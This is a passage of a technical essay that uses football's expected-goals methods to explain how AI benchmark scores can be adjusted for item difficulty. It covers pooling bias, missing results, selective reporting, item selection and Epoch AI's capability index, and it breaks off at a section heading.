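A larger change came from redefining the average player. An ordinary xG regression averages over shots, so frequent shooters count for more. Davis and Robberechts sorted players into nine groups by position and by how often they shoot. They then adjusted the xG values to match each group's actual scoring rate, using multi-calibration, a technique from research on fairness in AI. This gave nine versions of the average player, which they could combine by weighting each according to the number of players in its group.

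| Compared with | Expected goals from Messi's shots | Messi's GAX |
|---|---|---|
| The ordinary xG regression | 247.43 | 127.57 |
| The average player, weighting groups by number of players | 225.01 | 149.99 |
| The average attacker who shoots often | 274.3 | 100.7 |

Davis and Robberechts read the rise from 127.57 to 149.99 as the amount by which the ordinary method underrates Messi. But part of the rise may reflect the difficulty of other players' chances. Davis and Robberechts used few covariates in their xG regression, and Scholtes and Karakuş found that differences between playing positions nearly vanished once they added covariates such as the goalkeeper's location. If defenders score less often partly because their chances are worse than the shot location suggests, giving defenders more weight makes Messi's expected total too low and his GAX too high.

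The correction hardly affected the order of players. Davis and Robberechts recalculated GAX for the 63 players with at least five Premier League goals in 2015/16. The players who beat their xG did so by an average of 16.7% with the ordinary regression and 20.0% with the multi-calibrated one. Of the 25 players with the highest ordinary GAX, the first nine kept the same order, and none of their figures changed by as much as half a goal.

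| Player | Goals | GAX, ordinary regression | GAX, multi-calibrated | GAX, StatsBomb's xG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sergio Agüero | 20 | 6.49 | 6.90 | 6.29 |
| Riyad Mahrez | 13 | 6.03 | 6.35 | 5.84 |
| Harry Kane | 20 | 4.95 | 5.41 | 2.29 |
| Jamie Vardy | 19 | 4.74 | 5.13 | 1.45 |
| Anthony Martial | 11 | 4.64 | 5.00 | 4.10 |

Changing the xG provider made a much bigger difference. With StatsBomb's values, which use richer covariates, Kane drops from third to 18th among these 25 players and Vardy from fourth to 24th. This is most likely because their chances were better than distance and angle suggest, as the earlier comparison with Giroud indicated for Vardy. Davis and Robberechts add that a more complex xG method may absorb more of the players' skill. For a club ranking strikers, missing covariates are therefore a bigger concern than how the average player is defined.

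### Removing the player's shooting habits

Bajons and Kook repeated the Messi test with real shots. They added 2,499 of Messi's shots to 45,197 from the 2015/16 season and fitted three xG regressions: one to all the shots, one to the 2015/16 shots alone, and one only to shots by players with 30 shots or fewer. They computed GAX for the 136 players with at least 70 shots. GAX rose when the training data had fewer shots by strong finishers, and it rose most with the third regression.

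They propose a residualized GAX, which requires a second regression to predict whether a given player would be the one to take a shot in those circumstances:

residualized GAX = sum over all shots of (outcome − xG) × (1 if the player took it, otherwise 0, − predicted chance that the player took it)

This version changed much less from one xG regression to another, because an error shared by every shot from the same spot cancels out. For example, if a player takes a quarter of the shots from one spot, that player's shots get a weight of ¾ and everyone else's get −¼. The other players took three times as many shots, so if the xG is too low by the same amount for every shot, the weighted errors sum to zero.

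The method makes the estimate stable but does not recover the lost percentage point. For this player, the residualized figure is three percentage points per shot whether the xG is 0.13 or 0.12. To recover the true lead of four, the analyst must divide the sum by the sum of the squared weights. The main benefit Bajons and Kook claim is that the significance test is valid even when machine learning supplies the xG. By that test, neither Messi nor Cristiano Ronaldo was significantly above average in 2015/16.

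### The same arithmetic on a benchmark

AI evaluators usually compare far fewer models than a football league has competitors, so each model has more influence on the average. Suppose that model A answers 70% of a benchmark's items correctly and four others answer 60% each. If the evaluator defines difficulty as the average failure rate of all five, difficulty is 38% and the expected success rate is 62%. A then scores only 8 points above expectation, although it leads the other four by 10.

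| AI models in the average, including the one judged | Apparent size of a 10-point lead over the others |
|---|---|
| 2 | 5 points |
| 5 | 8 points |
| 20 | 9.5 points |
| 100 | 9.9 points |

Leaving A out when estimating the difficulty of its items is right for comparing A with the rest, and gives its correct lead of 10 points. The shared average is right for comparing A with B, another AI model, which scored 60%. It puts A at +8 and B at −2, so the gap is the correct 10 points. If every model is instead left out of its own average, B is compared with an average that includes A. Its expected rate is then 62.5%, so B appears to be 2.5 points below par and A appears to be 12.5 points ahead of it.

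The same restriction applies to kickers in American football. Susmann and D'Alessandro (2026), in *The Counterfactual Combine*, explain that subtracting expected from actual success compares each kicker with the players likely to take the same kicks. Since every kicker has a different comparison group, the results cannot be used to rank them. Statisticians who compare hospitals have long known about this limit.

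To rank 46 kickers, Susmann and D'Alessandro estimated how each would have done on the same 9,786 attempts. This requires that every kicker could have taken every kind of kick, and the estimate becomes uncertain for a kicker whose coach never lets him try long ones. Evaluators avoid this problem when every AI model has answered every item.

A regression that uses an item's failure rate as a covariate to predict model A's answer partly predicts that answer from itself, because the rate includes A's answer. With five AI models, each answer moves the rate by 20 percentage points, so an item looks easier whenever A answers it correctly. Using the failure rate of the other four models avoids this problem.

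### When stronger AI models get harder items

A regression that fits ability and difficulty together can still go wrong if it partially pools the abilities. Partial pooling assumes that all the abilities come from the same bell curve, whatever items the AI models faced, so it treats an AI model's ability as unrelated to the difficulty of its items. This assumption is false when evaluators reserve their hardest items for the strongest AI models.

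Suppose the strong AI models have an ability of 1 and answer items with an average difficulty of 1, while the weak ones have an ability of −1 and answer items with an average difficulty of −1. Both groups get about half their items right. Partial pooling pulls the two groups' estimated abilities towards each other. With a smaller gap in ability, the regression has to underestimate the effect of difficulty to fit the equal success rates. If it estimates that each unit of recorded difficulty lowers the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.6 instead of 1, adjusting for difficulty gives the strong AI models a lead of 1.2 instead of 2. Pooling then reduces that lead further.

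Hazlett and Wainstein (2022), in *Understanding, Choosing, and Unifying Multilevel and Fixed Effect Approaches*, call this "incomplete conditioning". They prove that, under standard assumptions, random effects are the same as fixed effects with a penalty on large values. The penalty keeps the group effects from absorbing all the differences between groups, so the model attributes the rest to the covariate. In their simulation, the covariate had a true slope of 1 and was correlated with the group effects.

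| Treatment of groups | Average error in the slope, 5 observations per group | Average error in the slope, 50 observations per group |
|---|---|---|
| No group effects | 0.657 | 0.658 |
| Random effects | 0.574 | 0.188 |
| Fixed effects | 0.014 | −0.002 |

Random effects removed little of the error when groups were small, so the problem is less serious for large benchmarks than for football. By the formula used earlier for players, a footballer with 100 shots keeps about 6.5% of an apparent advantage after pooling. If the abilities of AI models have a σ of 1, an AI model that gets half of 33 tasks right keeps 89%, and one that gets half of 5,000 items right keeps 99.9%. The bias is most likely to matter for AI models with few results, such as those tested on expensive agent tasks.

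The economist Yair Mundlak met a similar problem in agriculture. If skilled farm managers also use more fertilizer, the fertilizer looks more productive than it is. Bellemare and Millimet (2025), in *Retrospectives*, trace Mundlak's use of fixed effects to a 1961 article on this management bias. They credit his *On the Pooling of Time Series and Cross Section Data* (1978) with settling the dispute between fixed and random effects.

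Mundlak's solution was to add each group's average covariate to the regression. For AI models, this means splitting ability into two parts:

ability of AI model i = θ × (average difficulty of its items) + νᵢ

The first part captures any tendency for stronger AI models to receive harder items, and the regression pools only the remainder, νᵢ. If θ is zero, average difficulty and ability are unrelated and the ordinary regression is safe. The blog of the statistics program Stata describes a formal test of whether θ is zero. Hazlett and Wainstein show that when the regression includes the first part, the covariate's slope exactly equals the fixed-effects slope, provided the errors are independent and have equal variance. They prove this for linear regression, so the two slopes may not match exactly in a logistic regression.

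Bafumi and Gelman's *Fitting Multilevel Models When Predictors and Group Effects Correlate* (2006) tests the remedy on simulated data, with 100 observations in four groups. Over 1,000 repetitions, correlation between the covariate and the group effects made the covariate look more statistically significant than it should have. Adding the group averages made the results almost identical to those without the correlation. Researchers still often neglect the problem. Among the published studies that Hazlett and Wainstein checked, only one of 24 in education, 13 of 39 in political science and 10 of 19 in sociology addressed it.

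An evaluator who uses Mundlak's method has to report both parts of ability. In the example above, θ is 1 and every νᵢ is zero, because average difficulty fully predicts ability. A ranking by νᵢ alone would show the strong and weak AI models as equal, because the adjustment would have removed the skill the evaluator wanted to measure.

Treating the abilities as fixed effects avoids that risk because the regression doesn't pull the estimates toward the average, but it also loses partial pooling's protection against small samples. Jonjo Shelvey, who scored none of his 51 shots, would have an estimated effect of minus infinity, and so would an AI model that failed every task. Fixed effects therefore suit AI models with hundreds of results, including both successes and failures, better than they suit footballers. When all the AI models have answered the same items, the average item difficulty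 is the same for each model and this bias cannot arise.

### Estimating difficulty from other AI models

An evaluator can also keep the judged AI model out of the difficulty estimates altogether. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* does this with a regression that gives each item both a difficulty and a discrimination, which is how steeply the chance of success rises with ability:

log-odds of a right answer = discrimination × (ability − difficulty)

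The researchers estimated these two numbers for every item from the answers of 102 AI models on a public leaderboard. They then held the numbers fixed and estimated each new model's ability as the value that best explained its answers, again with some pull towards the average. They left the six models they planned to test, and others from the same families, out of the item estimates. Models from the same family are likely to do well on the same items, so including them could have made the difficulty estimates partly reflect the tested models' strengths.

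With fixed item parameters, the results of the AI model being judged cannot lower the difficulty estimates of its own items, so its 10-point lead does not shrink to 8. Testing another AI model later does not change earlier scores. AI models can also answer different items and still be scored on the same scale. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* relies on this to give each AI model the items most informative at its estimated ability level.

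The reported uncertainty, however, covers only the new AI model's answers and takes the item parameters as exact. With many calibrating AI models, the omitted error is usually small. Suppose all discriminations are 1 and every AI model has about an even chance on every item. With 102 calibrating AI models, each difficulty has a standard error of at least 0.2. Over 50 items, independent errors of that size average out to 0.03, which adds almost nothing to the standard error of 0.28 from the new AI model's own answers. With only five calibrating AI models, the difficulty errors average out to 0.13, and the true standard error is about 0.31.

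Choosing items by their estimated discrimination can make the omission worse. An item may rank high because chance made its discrimination look larger than it is, and the resulting ability estimate will then look too precise. This matters when the evaluator stops testing once the estimate seems precise enough. In one demonstration, the researchers ended each test once the standard error fell below the average gap between neighbouring AI models on the leaderboard, which took from about 20 to just over 80 items.

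Difficulty estimates are weakest for items that none of the 102 AI models solved. The data show that these items are hard but not how hard, so they all receive in effect the same maximum difficulty. A new AI model that is better than all 102 will soon start solving some of these items, but the fixed parameters cannot distinguish the easier ones from the harder ones. The researchers therefore recommend updating the calibration regularly with new results. If the new AI model were added to the other 102, it would have less than 1% of the weight in an item's average failure rate, but for items that it alone had solved, its own answers would be the only evidence that they can be solved.

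## Deciding whether a benchmark comparison needs adjustment

A football analyst always has to adjust for difficulty because no two players take the same shots, but an evaluator may not need to, since AI models can all be given the same items. The evaluator can check by looking for blanks in a table of results with a row for each AI model and a column for each item. If there are any, it helps to know how hard each AI model's items were on average and how many items each pair of AI models has in common.

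Results for some items are often missing even when every AI model was supposed to take the same test. *GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026) presents an 820-problem benchmark from Meta and reports that no two runs of leading AI models cover exactly the same items, because requests time out, image-handling software breaks, and some runs stop partway.

### Why a complete table needs no adjustment

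If the response table is complete and the Rasch model holds, no adjustment for difficulty can change the ranking by percentage. Under the Rasch model, the chance of a right answer is e^(ability − difficulty) / (1 + e^(ability − difficulty)), and the chance of a wrong one is 1 / (1 + e^(ability − difficulty)). Multiplying these chances over all the items gives the probability of an AI model's whole set of answers:

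e^(ability × number right) × e^(−total difficulty of the items it got right) / product over all items of (1 + e^(ability − difficulty))

Only the first factor contains both ability and the answers, and it depends on the answers only through the number correct. Two AI models with the same number correct therefore get the same estimated ability, even if one solved harder items and so must have missed easier ones.

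Suppose a test has three items, with difficulties of −1, 0 and 1, and an AI model gets two right. The chance that it missed the hardest item is 67%, against 24% for the middle one and 9% for the easiest. These chances are the same at every level of ability, so knowing which item it missed does not help estimate its ability. Statisticians therefore call the number right a sufficient statistic.

The best-fitting ability is the one at which a model's predicted chances of answering each item correctly add up to its number of correct answers. That sum rises with ability, so a higher score always gives a higher estimate. For example, one correct answer out of three gives −0.80, and two give 0.80. Neither adding covariates for item difficulty nor pulling every estimate towards the same average changes the order of the models. Adjustment does change the gaps between them, because equal differences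 in percentage points are not equal differences in log-odds.

The order can change when the Rasch model does not hold. If items differ in discrimination, right answers to the more discriminating ones should count for more. If AI models can guess, as on multiple-choice questions, a right answer to a very hard item is weaker evidence of ability than the Rasch model implies. An AI model that is strong in one topic and weak in another has no single ability, and its percentage depends on how many items the test has on each topic. Marking can matter too. Patel and colleagues used five AI models as judges and found that their leniency differed by up to 8.2 percentage points. An evaluator who used different judges for different AI models would have to adjust even a complete table for leniency.

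### A reversal caused by the mix of items

When the table has blanks, the ranking by percentage can be wrong even if the Rasch model holds. For example, if A and B each answer 100 items from a benchmark, but A gets mostly easy ones and B mostly hard ones, A can score higher even if B is more able.

| AI model | Easy items right | Hard items right | All items right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 68 of 80 (85%) | 7 of 20 (35%) | 75 of 100 (75%) |
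| B | 18 of 20 (90%) | 36 of 80 (45%) | 54 of 100 (54%) |

A leads by 21 percentage points overall, yet B does better on both the easy items (by 0.46 in log-odds) and the hard ones (by 0.42). This reversal is called Simpson's paradox. A's total is higher only because most of its items were easy. On a test with 50 items of each kind, the same success rates would give A 60% and B 67.5%.

A regression with one effect for the kind of item and one for the AI model combines the two gaps and puts B ahead by 0.43. The standard error is 0.44, so the 95% interval runs from −0.43 to 1.29. The adjustment therefore removes A's lead but doesn't establish that B is better. The raw lead is more misleading because it looks conclusive, at over three times its standard error of 6.6 points. Giving each AI model 50 items of each kind would have required no more items and reduced the standard error of the adjusted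 gap to 0.34. The adjusted result also assumes that A's easy items are as easy as B's, but items with the same label can differ in difficulty.

### Why answers are missing

How much adjustment can correct depends on why the answers are missing. An evaluator might save money by giving each AI model a random sample of the items. Plain percentages are then unbiased, though some AI models will get easier samples than others. For example, suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of easy and hard items, and an AI model gets 85% of the easy ones and 35% of the hard ones right. If it answers 100 randomly drawn items, its percentage has a standard error of 4.9 points. Adjusting for the mix of items reduces this to 4.2, which is useful but rarely decisive.

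Answers may instead be missing because of the items' recorded difficulty. For example, an evaluator might run the most expensive tasks only on the strongest AI models, or add harder items after testing the older ones. This biases the percentages, as it did for A and B. A regression can remove the bias if, among items of the same recorded difficulty, an AI model is as likely to succeed on the items it didn't answer as on those it did. Partial pooling can leave some of the bias when AI models have few results.

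Adjustment fails when answers are missing for unrecorded reasons that are related to the chance of success. Suppose an AI model would get half of 100 equally hard items right, but 20 of its runs time out.

| Cause of the 20 timeouts | Would have been right | Score if the evaluator drops them | Score if the evaluator counts them as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network faults | 10 of 20 | 40 of 80 (50%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
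| Long attempts that were going badly | 2 of 20 | 48 of 80 (60%) | 48 of 100 (48%) |

Dropping the timeouts gives the right score in the first case but a score 10 points too high in the second. Counting them as wrong gives a score 10 points too low in the first case and nearly right in the second. The evaluator can't tell from the completed answers which case applies, so they have to find out why the runs timed out.

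Patel and colleagues treat truncated and empty answers as missing because they attribute them to infrastructure. GPT-5.4 lost 2.3% of its attempts at its "X-High" thinking setting, which put its average there below its average at "High". Treating the lost attempts as missing put X-High ahead. Patel and colleagues call this the correct order, and more thinking plausibly helps. But they also say that such failures occur at higher thinking settings on harder problems. If an AI model thinks longest on the problems it is likely to get wrong, some of the lost attempts would have failed anyway. Patel and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 five times on every problem, so its other attempts at the same problems would provide some evidence of whether the lost ones would have failed.

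A simple check is to count all the missing answers as wrong, then all as right. With 2.3% missing, the score can move by at most 2.3 points, so the missing answers can't reverse a larger lead over an AI model with complete results. The evaluator also has to decide what the score should measure. To a user, an answer that never arrives is a failure, whatever the cause, but a refusal to answer a question about explosives does not show whether the AI model knows the answer.

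Selective reporting means choosing which results to leave out after seeing them. Suppose a developer tests an AI model on ten benchmarks, and chance moves each score up or down by about five points. If the developer publishes only the four scores that most exceed what we would expect from the model's ability, the model will look about 4.5 points better than it is. Adjusting for the difficulty of those four benchmarks does not remove this error, because it comes from luck in the scores.

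### Anchor items

To adjust for difficulty, an evaluator needs a way to compare the difficulty of the items that different AI models answered. Suppose model C gets 60% of one set of items right, and model D gets 60% of another. The two models may be equally able and their items equally hard, or D may be 2 logits more able and its items 2 logits harder. The Rasch model predicts the same results in both cases, so collecting more answers from each model on its own set can't show which is true.

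Anchor items, which all the AI models compared have answered, can separate ability from difficulty. Suppose C and D also answer 20 equally hard anchor items, and C gets 12 right while D gets 15. D is then ahead by 0.69 in log-odds, and the software can use this lead to estimate how much harder D's other items are than C's. The standard error of the lead is also 0.69. Thousands of extra items for C alone or D alone would not reduce it, because each new item would add another unknown difficulty. To reduce it, the evaluator needs more anchor items, other AI models that have answered items from both sets, or covariates that predict difficulty well.

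An error in the anchors affects the whole comparison. If D's training data had included the answers to three anchor items, D could score 15 instead of 12 and appear to lead by 0.69 without being any better than C. Evaluators should therefore choose anchors that are unlikely to have leaked.

### Averages and regressions on simulated data

Kang (2026) used simulations in *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* to measure how badly plain averages rank systems when results are missing. The simulations covered 12 language models on eight tasks from GLUE, an older language benchmark; ten drugs in six hospitals; ten self-driving systems in six driving environments; and eight cybersecurity products against six kinds of attack. Each system attempted each item it faced 200 to 1,000 times.

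Kang knew each system's true ability and so could check two rankings against it. One used the average success rate, and the other used a regression that gave each item a difficulty and a discrimination. Kang measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect match and around 0 for a random order. The figures below are averages over 20 repetitions.

| Simulated results | Cells filled | Difficulty gap, easiest to hardest item | Rank correlation, plain average | Rank correlation, regression |
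|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 100% | 1.61 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Drugs | 65% | 2.50 | 0.922 | 0.996 |
| Self-driving systems | 60% | 2.50 | 0.916 | 1.000 |
| Cybersecurity products | 67% | 3.50 | 0.809 | 1.000 |

The plain average ranked the language models perfectly even though the tasks' discriminations ranged from 1.08 to 3.21. Using ten systems and ten items, Kang then varied the share of missing results from 0% to 70% and the difficulty gap from 0.5 to 5. The average's rank correlation fell as low as 0.77 when results were missing at random and as low as 0.24 when the missing results depended on difficulty. In the difficulty-dependent runs, the regression's correlation stayed at 0.993 or above.

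The set-up favours the regression. Kang acknowledges deliberately generating the data from the same formula that the regression fits. Real AI models have strengths and weaknesses that the formula leaves out. Kang also chose which items some of the systems faced, giving a weak cybersecurity product only the three easiest attacks and the best product only the four hardest. The average's correlation was 0.809 in all 20 repetitions, so the repetitions add little to a single example.

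Two other features make the regression easier here than on a real benchmark. With 500 attempts per item, each success rate is accurate to about two percentage points, whereas an AI model often answers a benchmark item only once. Also, whether a result was missing never depended on how the attempt would have turned out, and adjustment can't correct for that kind of dependence. The small number of items, however, exaggerates the harm from randomly missing results. An AI model that faces three items out of ten can easily draw three hard ones, but a random sample of 300 out of 1,000 will be close to average in difficulty.

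The simulation is therefore stronger evidence that averages can fail than that regressions will succeed. Kang recommends plain averages when more than 95% of cells are filled and items differ little in difficulty, and a regression otherwise. This is too cautious for complete tables, since Kang's averages achieved correlations above 0.95 at full coverage whatever the difficulty gap. The 95% threshold is too lenient for incomplete tables, because someone who leaves out even 5% of results after seeing them can distort a close comparison.

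### Linking AI models tested on different benchmarks

The gaps are largest when evaluators compare AI models from different years, which have often taken different benchmarks. The research organisation Epoch AI combines such results in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), treating each benchmark as if it were one large item. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

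C is the AI model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope, α, corresponds to discrimination. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. To go from 20% to 80%, an AI model has to gain about 35 points of capability on WeirdML but about 13 on ARC-AGI.

Epoch AI's *Overview* explains that scores from AI models tested on several benchmarks show how hard those benchmarks are relative to one another. Suppose an AI model scores 80% on an old benchmark and 30% on a new one, and both benchmarks have a slope of 0.1. The new benchmark is then 22 points harder. An AI model that scores 50% on the new benchmark is therefore 22 points more capable than one that scores 50% on the old one, even if the two models were never tested on the same benchmark.

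Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and reports scores for 264 AI models. Anthropic has applied the method to both internal and public benchmarks, according to a set of notes titled *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. A benchmark run only on one company's AI models can help compare those models with each other, but it doesn't link them to other companies' models.

In November 2026, Epoch AI switched to a Bayesian regression, which produces many plausible sets of values, like the one used to compare Vardy and Giroud. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) says the switch was made to better justify the estimates of uncertainty and to compare AI models directly. Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score at 130 and GPT-5's at 150, so those two scores have no uncertainty, and every other AI model's 90% interval describes its position relative to them.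 To compare two other AI models, an analyst should again take the difference between their scores in each set.

Epoch AI's index adjusts for difficulty but pools only the benchmarks' slopes and noise levels, not the AI models' capabilities. Epoch AI assumes in advance that every capability within a wide range is equally likely, which amounts to treating the capabilities as fixed effects. Pooling therefore does not protect the capability estimates against small samples. Epoch AI instead leaves out any AI model with fewer than four scores between 10% and 90%.

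Some of the index's results depend on technical choices. The Bayesian regression cannot handle scores of exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch AI changes them to 0.1% and 99.9%. *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) identifies this as a weakness. A score of 99.9% has log-odds of 6.9, compared with 4.6 for 99%. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.08, that difference corresponds to 29 points of capability, although an AI model's other scores would limit the effect on its index.

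Selective reporting is another risk, as Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges. Scores for 14 of the 59 benchmarks come from developers' own reports. Epoch AI runs 13 of the others itself and takes scores for the remaining 32 from outside leaderboards, which limits the problem. It also uses each AI model's highest score on a benchmark across settings such as thinking effort. This is reasonable for measuring the most an AI model can do, but it favours AI models tested in more settings.

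*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, assumes that one number can capture an AI model's capabilities. If that assumption is wrong, a model's score on the index depends on which benchmarks it was tested on. Epoch AI's page of summaries of Alexander Barry's work gives an example from September 2026. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the general index but trailed it by 164 to 167 on a version limited to software engineering.

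Epoch AI says that a ten-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. A critic disagrees in *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, arguing that modelling assumptions determine the size of the intervals. The objection also applies to the Rasch model, because the spacing between abilities depends on the choice of log-odds, although their order does not if the table is complete. The critic adds that AI models influence the benchmarks used to measure them.

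### Items kept because AI models failed them

Even a complete table can mislead if the benchmark's items were chosen using AI models' answers. Humanity's Last Exam, one of the 59 benchmarks in the ECI, tested questions on leading AI models of the time and used their failures to decide which questions to accept. Kelly and colleagues (2026) built *Humanity's First Exam* from questions that are easy for people but that some AI model had already got wrong. This is a sensible way to make a benchmark hard, but it penalises the AI models whose failures determined the selection.

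Suppose AI models S and N are equally able. Each has a 60% chance of correctly answering each of 500 candidate questions and a 20% chance on each of another 500, so each model would get about 400 of the 1,000 right. The benchmark's makers test S, discard the 400 questions it gets right and keep the 600 it gets wrong. N should get about 200 of those 600 right, or 33%.

S's score on the finished benchmark depends on how consistent its answers are. It will score 0% if it repeats its earlier answers, and 33%, the same as N, if its earlier failures were pure bad luck. Real AI models fall in between, because some of their errors come from lasting gaps in knowledge and others from chance. S could therefore trail N by up to 33 points even though the two are equally able.

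A regression can't correct this because it can't distinguish a question set selected against S from low ability in S. All 600 columns of the table are full, but the 400 discarded questions are missing from it because S answered them correctly. N would have answered only about half of those correctly.

The selection will also lower the scores of AI models that share S's weaknesses, such as later versions from the same developer, though by less. Progress measured from the AI models used for the selection will look too fast. In a linked index, those models' low scores make the benchmark seem harder than it is, so the index rates other AI models tested on it too highly. The effect should be small for an AI model with dozens of scores but could matter for one with only four.

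Evaluators can avoid the problem by comparing only AI models that were not used to select the questions and do not closely resemble those that were. Benchmark makers can correct it by keeping a random sample of the rejected questions. If they kept 40 of the 400 that S got right and counted each one ten times, the expected scores of S and N would both return to 40%.

Selecting test-takers by their success creates the opposite bias. Patel and colleagues gave 246 people 20 random problems each and let them use AI. They report an ability of 1.73 for the top 15, higher than any AI model working alone, though they describe the experiment as a pilot. They picked the 15 by their estimated ability on those same problems, so part of the lead is probably luck, as it would be for a league's top scorers by scoring rate. Testing the 15 on new problems would show how much of the lead was luck.

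## Writing the regression for benchmark results

When AI models have answered different items, an evaluator can adjust for difficulty with much the same regression that football analysts use for shots. The item's covariates replace the circumstances of the shot, and the AI model's ability replaces the player's effect. The benchmark version adds an item residual for difficulty that the covariates do not explain.

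### The terms

For AI model m and item i, the regression is:

log-odds of success = μ + aₘ − (w₁x₁ᵢ + w₂x₂ᵢ + … + rᵢ)

with aₘ ~ N(0, σ²) and rᵢ ~ N(0, τ²)

The AI model's ability is aₘ. The term in brackets is the item's difficulty, which equals its covariates (x) times their weights (w), plus its residual (rᵢ). The intercept, μ, is the log-odds that an average AI model succeeds on an item whose covariates and residual are all zero.

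Suppose the only covariate is the time a skilled person needs, counted in doublings from one hour, and each doubling adds 0.5 to the difficulty. A four-hour task is two doublings, which add 1.0 to its difficulty. If μ is 0.4, the AI model's ability is 0.8 and the task's residual is 0.6, the log-odds of success are 0.4 + 0.8 − (1.0 + 0.6) = −0.4, a 40% chance of success. Without the residual, the prediction would be 55%.

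The football regression has no difficulty residual for individual shots because each shot happens only once, so the analyst cannot tell hidden difficulty from bad luck. But if thirty of forty AI models fail a benchmark item that looks easy from its covariates, the regression can give that item a positive residual.

The regression partially pools the abilities and the item residuals. It does not pool the intercept or the weights, because there are few of them and each is estimated from many answers.

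| Term | Partially pooled? | A reasonable starting assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept, μ | No | Bell curve centred on 0, width 2.5 |
| Ability, aₘ | Yes, towards the average AI model | Bell curve of width σ, with σ probably below 2 |
| Weight, w, of a standardized covariate | No | Bell curve centred on 0, width 1 |
| Item residual, rᵢ | Yes, towards the difficulty that the covariates predict | Bell curve of width τ, with τ probably below 2 |

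These starting assumptions, or priors, matter most when there are few data. For σ and τ, which cannot be negative, analysts often use a half-normal prior, the right-hand half of a bell curve centred on zero. With a scale of 1, this prior gives each a 95% probability of being below 2. *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (2026) used the intercept and item priors in the table to analyse 72 separately trained language models, but set the scale to 0.5 for the spread between training runs, which was expected to be smaller. Luettgau and colleagues recommend simulating results from the priors before fitting the regression. If most of the simulated AI models score near 0% or 100%, the priors are too wide.

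### Fixing the scale

As in the Rasch model, the evaluator has to choose a zero point, which they can do by centring the abilities and the item residuals on zero. If the evaluator treats the abilities as fixed effects, they have to set the zero point directly, for instance at the ability of one reference AI model.

The unit of the scale is harder to hold constant. Logistic regression measures every effect relative to the luck left in a single answer, and it fixes the variance of that luck at π²/3, or 3.29. De Boeck (2008), in *Random Item IRT Models*, notes that omitting a source of variation shrinks the other effects, because the regression then counts that variation as luck. If the item residuals have a standard deviation of 1 and the regression omits them, an ability gap of 1 will appear as about 0.86. Two regressions with different terms can therefore give different ability gaps between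 the same AI models even when they give the same success rates.

### Explanatory item response models

Psychologists developed this kind of regression for school tests and questionnaires. The Rasch model does not explain why one item is harder than another, or why one person is more able. In *Descriptive and explanatory item response models*, Wilson and De Boeck call such a regression descriptive on both sides. It becomes explanatory when covariates account for the differences between items, between persons, or both. With AI models in place of persons, there are four possibilities:

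| | Each AI model has its own ability | Covariates, such as release date, predict ability |
|---|---|---|
| Each item has its own difficulty | Rasch model | Latent regression |
| Covariates predict difficulty | Linear logistic test model | Latent regression with the linear logistic test model |

Gerhard Fischer's linear logistic test model of 1973 replaced the separate item difficulties with a weighted sum:

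difficulty of item i = w₁x₁ᵢ + w₂x₂ᵢ + …

The covariates were typically the mental operations that an item required. The formula has no residual, so it treats two items that require the same operations as equally hard. De Boeck, Bakker and colleagues (2011), in *The Estimation of Item Response Models with the lmer Function*, compare the formula to an ordinary regression that explains all the variance and note that the data almost always reject it. Janssen and colleagues added a residual in 2004, and De Boeck developed that version further in 2008.

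Test theory and mixed-effects regression use the same formulas for different purposes. *Item Response Theory* (2021) explains that researchers who use mixed-effects regressions usually want the weights and treat the random effects as a nuisance, whereas test designers want to measure the individuals. Explanatory item response models serve both purposes. An evaluator mainly wants the abilities, but needs good weights to adjust them. *What Makes Something Hard(er)?* (2026) lists these regressions among the current ways to estimate question difficulty, alongside methods that predict it from the question's text alone.

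### Why omitting the residual makes estimates look too certain

De Boeck compared Fischer's formula with the version that has a residual, using data from a questionnaire on verbal aggression. In it, 316 psychology students read about frustrating situations, such as a bus that fails to stop, and said whether they would curse, scold or shout, or would want to. The 24 items differed in who was to blame, which response they described, and whether they asked about wanting or doing. An item is "difficult" here if few students say yes to it.

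| Covariate | Weight without residual (standard error) | Weight with residual (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Doing it, not just wanting to | 0.68 (0.06) | 0.71 (0.15) |
| Someone else is to blame | −1.03 (0.06) | −1.05 (0.15) |
| Response blames someone (cursing, scolding) | −1.35 (0.05) | −1.40 (0.12) |
| Response vents frustration (cursing, shouting) | −0.70 (0.05) | −0.70 (0.12) |

The weights hardly changed, but their standard errors more than doubled, even though the covariates explained an unusually large share (87.5%) of the variance in item difficulty. The remaining variance was 0.16, so a typical residual was about 0.4.

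The 7,584 answers came from only 24 items, so the regression estimates whether doing is "harder" than wanting by comparing 12 items of one kind with 12 of the other. If each item has a residual of about 0.4, the choice of items alone will make the two averages differ by about 0.16 (0.4 × √(2/12)). Combining this with the 0.06 from the students' answers gives a standard error of 0.17. De Boeck's two programs gave 0.15 and 0.17. More students would reduce only the 0.06, so estimating the weight precisely requires more items.

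The weights in this example are large enough to be convincing with or without the residual. But a weight of 0.2 would be more than three standard errors from zero without the residual and only slightly more than one with it. A benchmark with 24 tasks has the same limit on precision, and testing more AI models does not remove it.

Omitting the residuals can also make a comparison of abilities look too certain. Suppose an evaluator gives AI model C 15 tasks and AI model D 15 others with the same covariates, and each model attempts each of its tasks ten times with about an even chance of success. A regression without residuals treats these as 150 independent observations per AI model and gives a standard error of 0.23 for the gap in ability. If the residuals have a standard deviation of 1, the correct standard error is about 0.43, because D's tasks may have been harder than C's in unrecorded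 ways. The residuals would cancel if both AI models attempted the same 15 tasks.

### How much of its own estimate an AI model keeps

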